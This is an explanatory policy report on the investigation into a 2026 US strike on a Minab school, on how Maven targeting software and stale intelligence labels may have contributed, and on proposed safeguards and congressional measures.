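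After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the United States paid China and the victims under an agreement between the two governments, even though China rejected the American explanation. A similar agreement over Minab would not require the two sides to agree on Maven's role or on whether the strike was reckless, but the United States would have to negotiate with Iran, which it has been fighting.

### The unpublished Pentagon report

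In March, the Pentagon gave its main investigation to a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted findings in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's reporting, but officials wanted more work on the causes. In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was ongoing, and no one had made a final decision on timing.

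The elections took place on 3 November. ABC Color reported that the Pentagon still had not released its conclusions on 27 November. No published version had appeared by early December. The delay is consistent with the plan Bloomberg described, but it doesn't prove that the elections were the cause, since the report remained unpublished after them.

The military also held back a more routine review. Analysts normally assess a major strike in three stages, and they completed the first two within a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually brings together all the available intelligence, but nobody had ordered that stage by early July. One unnamed source told CNN that it could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undermined President Trump's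 claim to have "obliterated" the programme. Both reasons may have played a part.

Sources also told CNN that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews from the Minab investigation to a few officers. Commanders still launching strikes on Iran therefore could not easily learn what had gone wrong.

The missing records affect the explanations and the legal judgements in different ways.

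| What the report could reveal | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Whether the Minab entry carried a warning about its age, and who dismissed it | Whether a commander was reckless |
| The exact words of the 2019 note | Whether an analyst had recognised a school or only a change to the site |
| Whether intelligence agencies vetted the site again | Whether the check failed or never happened |
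| What staff believed Maven would flag | How far trust in software caused the mistake |
| Who set the timing of the missiles, and when | Whether anyone could have stopped the second hit |

Even if the analyst's 2019 note did identify a school, it would not prove that any commander in 2026 knew.

In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that this law is poorly suited to giving the public quick clarity after attacks that kill civilians. At Minab, for example, photographs show that the building was a school, but judging guilt also requires the classified file and the messages of the people who used it. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the attack broke the law, still relying on the evidence then available. A second part, Just Security's *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab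 Elementary School Part II* (2026), followed a day later.

Publication might not settle every question. The investigating general was from the military, though from outside Central Command, and the Pentagon could remove the most useful passages, as it did from the Kabul inquiry. Amnesty and the UN mission have called for an independent investigation.

Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful" in October, when negotiators were working on a defence bill. The House version of the bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, so the 30 days would not yet have begun.

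## March–December 2026: changes to the checks, made and proposed

The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, but enough has leaked for officials, former officers and lawmakers to argue over remedies. The only new check reported to be in use is a set of functions that Palantir added to Maven. Some of the other proposed remedies predate the war.

### Maven's second look at the intelligence

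The new functions recheck the intelligence behind a target, according to one unnamed person who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. They look for anything that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

If Palantir built these functions after the strike, Maven probably had no such check when staff loaded the Minab site. That would favour Palantir's account over Bo's suggestion that such platforms could already flag old data.

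How the re-review works is not public. A program might compare the function each source lists for the building, or a language model might read the whole file and pick out words such as "pupils". Either method would have found the school only if Maven held a source that contradicted the label. The analyst's 2019 remark was in a system with no link to the target database, and nobody has said whether Maven can now read it.

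The word "anomalies" could cover a school recorded as a barracks or a mistyped coordinate. Judging the functions would take the number of targets reviewed, false alarms and missed errors. A command could measure the last of these by planting records of known schools and clinics under old military labels. If the software caught every one of n planted errors, the miss rate could still plausibly be as high as

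3 ÷ n

at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A perfect score on 50 planted errors is therefore compatible with missing 6 percent, and it would take about 300 to bring that limit down to 1 percent.

A partly effective check could also make reviewers less careful. A reviewer who has seen Maven flag a wrong label has more reason to trust it when it gives no warning. Palantir does not accept responsibility for finding bad intelligence, so it is unclear who is accountable if the new functions miss a school.

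### Public maps and school registers

Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person, The Decoder reports. This would address the mistake made in Minab, where a civilian building was recorded as military. A program would search maps, business directories and official school registers for schools or clinics within perhaps 100 metres of each target's coordinates, and flag the target if it found one.

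Such a search would very likely have found the wrong label on the Minab school. But one case chosen after the event is weak evidence of how many other wrong labels a search would find, and nobody has published a trial on a real target list.

Matching the records by name is difficult because English-language reports variously spell the school's name Shajareh Tayyebeh, Shajarah Tayyebeh and Shajareh Tayyiba. A search for one spelling could miss the others. Searching by location and in Persian script would be safer, but matching by location can also go wrong. Public maps of China, for example, use a coordinate system that shifts places by up to several hundred metres, and a program that ignored the shift could attach a school to the wrong building.

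Public maps are incomplete. UNICEF's Giga project had to search satellite images for schools because many governments had no full list. An incomplete map can still help if it is used only to raise doubts about a target, but a missing entry should never count as evidence that a building is military.

Falsification is a more serious problem. Anyone can edit some public maps, so an enemy could label a missile depot a kindergarten. If a listing automatically removed a site from the target list, a government could protect its whole arsenal in an afternoon. If a listing only sent the site to an analyst, who spent ten minutes on each one, 500 fake schools would take about 83 hours to dismiss. That workload is tolerable in peacetime but would be a real obstacle three days before a war.

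Saving dated copies of the maps before a crisis would reduce the problem. An eight-year-old entry deserves more weight than one that first appeared last week, especially if the school has also posted exam results and photographs. Staff could also use the copies to find real schools whose listings have since been deleted, or that they can no longer look up because the country has cut off its internet.

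### Notification by aid groups

Humanitarian organisations can send the coordinates of their buildings to the armed forces, either directly or through the UN's humanitarian office, which has run notification systems in Syria, Yemen and Gaza. This helps fill in missing records and correct outdated ones, with information from people who know what the buildings are for.

Notification has had mixed results. The Kunduz hospital's coordinates had reached several headquarters before the gunship attacked it. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen workers in Gaza after the charity had coordinated its route with the army. The army later said it had misidentified the convoy. In both cases the attackers' side had the information, but the people firing did not use it. Notification also depends on the good faith of those who receive it. A UN inquiry examined attacks on hospitals,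 schools and other sites in north-west Syria, some of which were on the UN's list. It found in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies were probably responsible for several of the attacks.

An ordinary Iranian primary school had no such channel to Washington. Iran's education ministry could have sent a list of schools, but American planners would have had reason to suspect that some were disguised military sites. A neutral body such as UNICEF might be more credible if it checked a sample of the entries. A civilian building keeps its legal protection even if nobody has reported it, so a command would also have to stop its staff from treating unlisted buildings as fair targets.

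### Proposals from the Center for Naval Analyses

Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who had studied civilian deaths for the Joint Chiefs, proposed using AI to protect civilians four years before Minab, in a 2022 report with Andrew Ilachinski. The two wrote it for the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works mainly for the US government. They examined how past strikes had gone wrong and considered where software could give a warning.

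Lewis and Ilachinski proposed an alert when civilians enter the target area. In Kabul, such an alert might have detected the child whom the strike cell missed two minutes before launch. They also proposed software that compares the image used for the damage estimate with a newer one and reports any differences. A third proposal was a warning that observers may have confused one object with another, as the Kunduz crew did when it mistook the hospital for the intelligence compound. They also suggested training software to recognise protective symbols such as the red cross.

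These ideas mostly suit strikes in which somebody is watching the target. For a Tomahawk strike, an alert about people at a gate would need a drone or a very recent satellite image. Schools rarely carry a protective symbol. Comparing images comes closest to addressing the problem in Minab, but it would have revealed nothing if the older image already showed the wall.

The argument for the proposals is based on studies of past mistakes, which show where a warning would have been useful. Field trials would have to test whether the software would have given that warning in time and how often it would have raised false alarms.

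### An expiry date on labels

An expiry date on a building's label would be stricter than the warnings about old intelligence that commanders reportedly set aside before the Iran strikes. Once the label expired, planners could not use the record for a target until someone had determined again what the building was used for.

The expiry period for a building's label has to start when someone last actually checked the building's function, not when its image or record was last updated. In Minab, an expiry date on the imagery alone could have led to a clear new image of the playground without any change to the old label.

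Shorter limits mean fewer wrong labels and more work. If a small share c of sites changes use each year, and analysts recheck every site once in T years, the average share of wrong labels is roughly

c × T ÷ 2

The table applies this to an invented database of 10,000 sites, of which 1 percent change use each year. It assumes two hours per check and analysts who always reach the right answer.

| Years between checks | Average number of wrong labels | Analyst hours per year |
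|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 250 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 2,000 |

A two-year limit would require about six full-time analysts, a small number for the US military, though it may struggle to find them. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting was a moribund career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017.

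Staff under pressure could renew labels without checking the evidence, which would make the database look current without making it more accurate. Requiring them to name the source they used would make this easier to detect. Introducing the rule just before a war would also fail, because it would either empty the target list or force commanders to waive the rule. Updating several thousand North Korean records took more than a year.

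### Connecting the analysts' notes

The 2019 remark about the Minab site is the strongest argument for linking the target database to the systems in which analysts record what they see. The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. A link would attach each remark to the record's identification number, so anyone who opened the target file would see it.

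Once a remark is displayed, somebody still has to decide what it means, which is harder. Without that decision, a note saying "new wall" could sit in a target file for years, just as it sat outside one. A better design would keep the remark open until the agency responsible for the record either changed the function code or explained in writing why it had not. The Pentagon could build this into MARS, the delayed replacement for the old database, or add it sooner as a simple daily transfer between existing systems.

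The link could attach a remark to the wrong place. If a school shares its identification number with the military compound around it, a note about the school might appear on the record for the whole compound, where a reader could mistake it for a minor change to one corner. Remarks therefore need coordinates or an outline as well as an identification number.

### Compulsory vetting

The rules allow target vetting to be skipped, and it is unclear whether Central Command skipped it before attacking Iran. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, The Decoder reports.

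Making vetting compulsory for every deliberate target would remove that uncertainty, but it would be slow. At the recommended 20 candidates a session, vetting 1,000 targets would take 50 sessions, or five a day to finish within the ten working days the rules allow. Planners with years to prepare can manage that, but planners given a few days' notice of a much larger attack would have to choose fewer targets or rush the votes.

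Even a compulsory vote can fail to verify a target if the agencies abstain or all rely on the same old entry. The rule would be more useful if it required at least one agency to confirm the target's function from evidence newer than a set date. Urgent strikes would need an exemption, which commanders would have to justify case by case to stop planners from labelling non-urgent strikes as urgent.

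### The authority to stop a strike

All these measures produce more warnings. Critics can fairly object that the US military had warnings before the Belgrade strike, and reportedly before the Minab strike, but attacked anyway.

More staff would help where nobody has time to open the flags, as in the earlier example of 1,000 sites. Where staff lack the authority to stop a strike, a different default would help: an unresolved flag about civilian use would put the strike on hold until an officer signed a written reason for proceeding. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target could only raise his doubts by telephone. Under a rule like this, they would have stopped the strike unless somebody senior had accepted responsibility for overruling him.

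Analysts also have to believe that raising a problem won't end their careers, or a rule that lets them hold a target would be of little use. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* reports that General Jeffrey Kruse lost his job as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency over the agency's unwelcome assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

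Restoring the civilian-harm teams would provide people whose main task is to look for such problems. There are no published figures on how many wrong targets the old teams caught, so the case for restoring them rests mostly on the kind of work they did. The Pentagon would also have to require the teams' review and give them the target list early, because planners could otherwise leave them out again.

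### A log of AI use

A log could show whether software makes mistakes like the strike on the school more or less common, though it would not have prevented that strike. With a log, the US military could also have answered Airwars's question about the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The notices already attached to AI-generated intelligence products contain some of the information a log would need.

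An "AI used" checkbox in the log would soon be useless, since almost every target passes through Maven. The log would have to record which program produced which output, its version and score, who reviewed it and which other sources that person opened. It should also record when the software gave no warning, because the suspected failure in Minab was that people wrongly relied on the absence of a warning.

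Useful comparisons would require many strikes. To detect a rise in mistaken targets from 1 percent to 2 percent, with the usual 80 percent chance of finding it, the standard approximation gives

16 × 0.015 × 0.985 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,400

strikes in each group. US forces hit 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March, so a single campaign could provide enough. Analysts would still have to allow for the possibility that staff use the software more on difficult targets.

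The larger obstacle is finding out which strikes hit civilians, because a log of AI use can't be compared with outcomes until they are known. The Intercept (2026) reported in August that 15 attacks from the 2025 US campaign in Yemen were still under review more than a year later.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress can turn some of these proposals into law through the annual defence bill. The versions from the House and Senate armed services committees would mostly require information about past strikes. Their main provisions on Minab would do little to change how staff check future targets.

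The Senate committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Military Times (2026). Section 354, as printed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit the Office of the Secretary of Defense to spending a quarter of its travel money until the secretary meets seven conditions. One is to give the armed services committees the unredacted investigations of the Minab strike and three strikes in Yemen, with supporting documents.

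The Pentagon can postpone the 30-day deadline in the House version by keeping the investigation open. Under the Senate's wording, the travel money stays frozen for as long as the Pentagon delays. Neither provision requires the Pentagon to publish anything.

Among its Yemen entries, the Senate bill lists a strike on 28 April 2025 on the "Ayn Wadi Barracks Warehouses". That day, a US strike hit a detention centre for African migrants in Saada. An official told The Intercept that the attack killed 68 people, and an Amnesty report found that it killed no combatants. If the bill's entry refers to this attack, official language still described the building as a barracks more than a year later.

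Both bills also deal with military AI. The *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027*, from the committee's Democrats, describes new requirements for testing, human involvement and auditability, along with a programme to track AI incidents. If the programme counted only malfunctions as incidents, Minab might not qualify, because people supplied the wrong label and the software may have worked as designed.

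| Measure | What it would do | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1057 of the 2018 defence act | Requires annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties | In force |
| Senate section 354 | Withholds travel money until committees receive the Minab and Yemen investigations | Proposed |
| House provision on Minab | Requires the final report within 30 days of completion | Proposed |
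| Senate section 1046 | Requires a progress report on the Pentagon's civilian-harm instruction | Proposed |
| Senate sections 1650 and 1653 | Set sourcing rules for AI outputs and rules on human oversight of force | Proposed |
| House AI provisions | Require auditability and the tracking of AI incidents | Proposed |

The sourcing rule in section 1650 could matter most for checking buildings. If every AI-written summary had to identify the records behind it, an officer could see when four documents calling a site a barracks all came from one old entry. The progress report in section 1046 might reveal vacancies in the civilian-harm teams but would not fill them.

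None of the proposals was law by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and that spending and Iran were among the main disputes. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* also described the negotiations as unfinished. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses. Democrats take over the armed services committees that day, with Adam Smith in line to chair the House committee and Jack Reed the Senate's, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats could then demand the Minab file whether or not the bill had passed.

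### What the Pentagon and Central Command have announced

Hegseth promised in March that the Pentagon would get to the truth about Minab and "share it when we have it", according to Fox News, but he set no deadline.

Admiral Cooper told Congress that Central Command was working to improve how it limits civilian harm. In October the command held a symposium on the subject in Tampa with technical experts and some foreign allies, The Straits Times reported. A spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, described such meetings as a regular part of the command's culture. The command did not say that it had restored the nine posts cut from its civilian-harm team, made vetting compulsory or set a new limit on how old intelligence can be.

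The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. The Decoder presents this as a move towards automated cross-checks. An agent could look up 1,000 sites on public maps overnight, but agents could also draft target lists faster, and the Pentagon has not said how much it will use them for each task.
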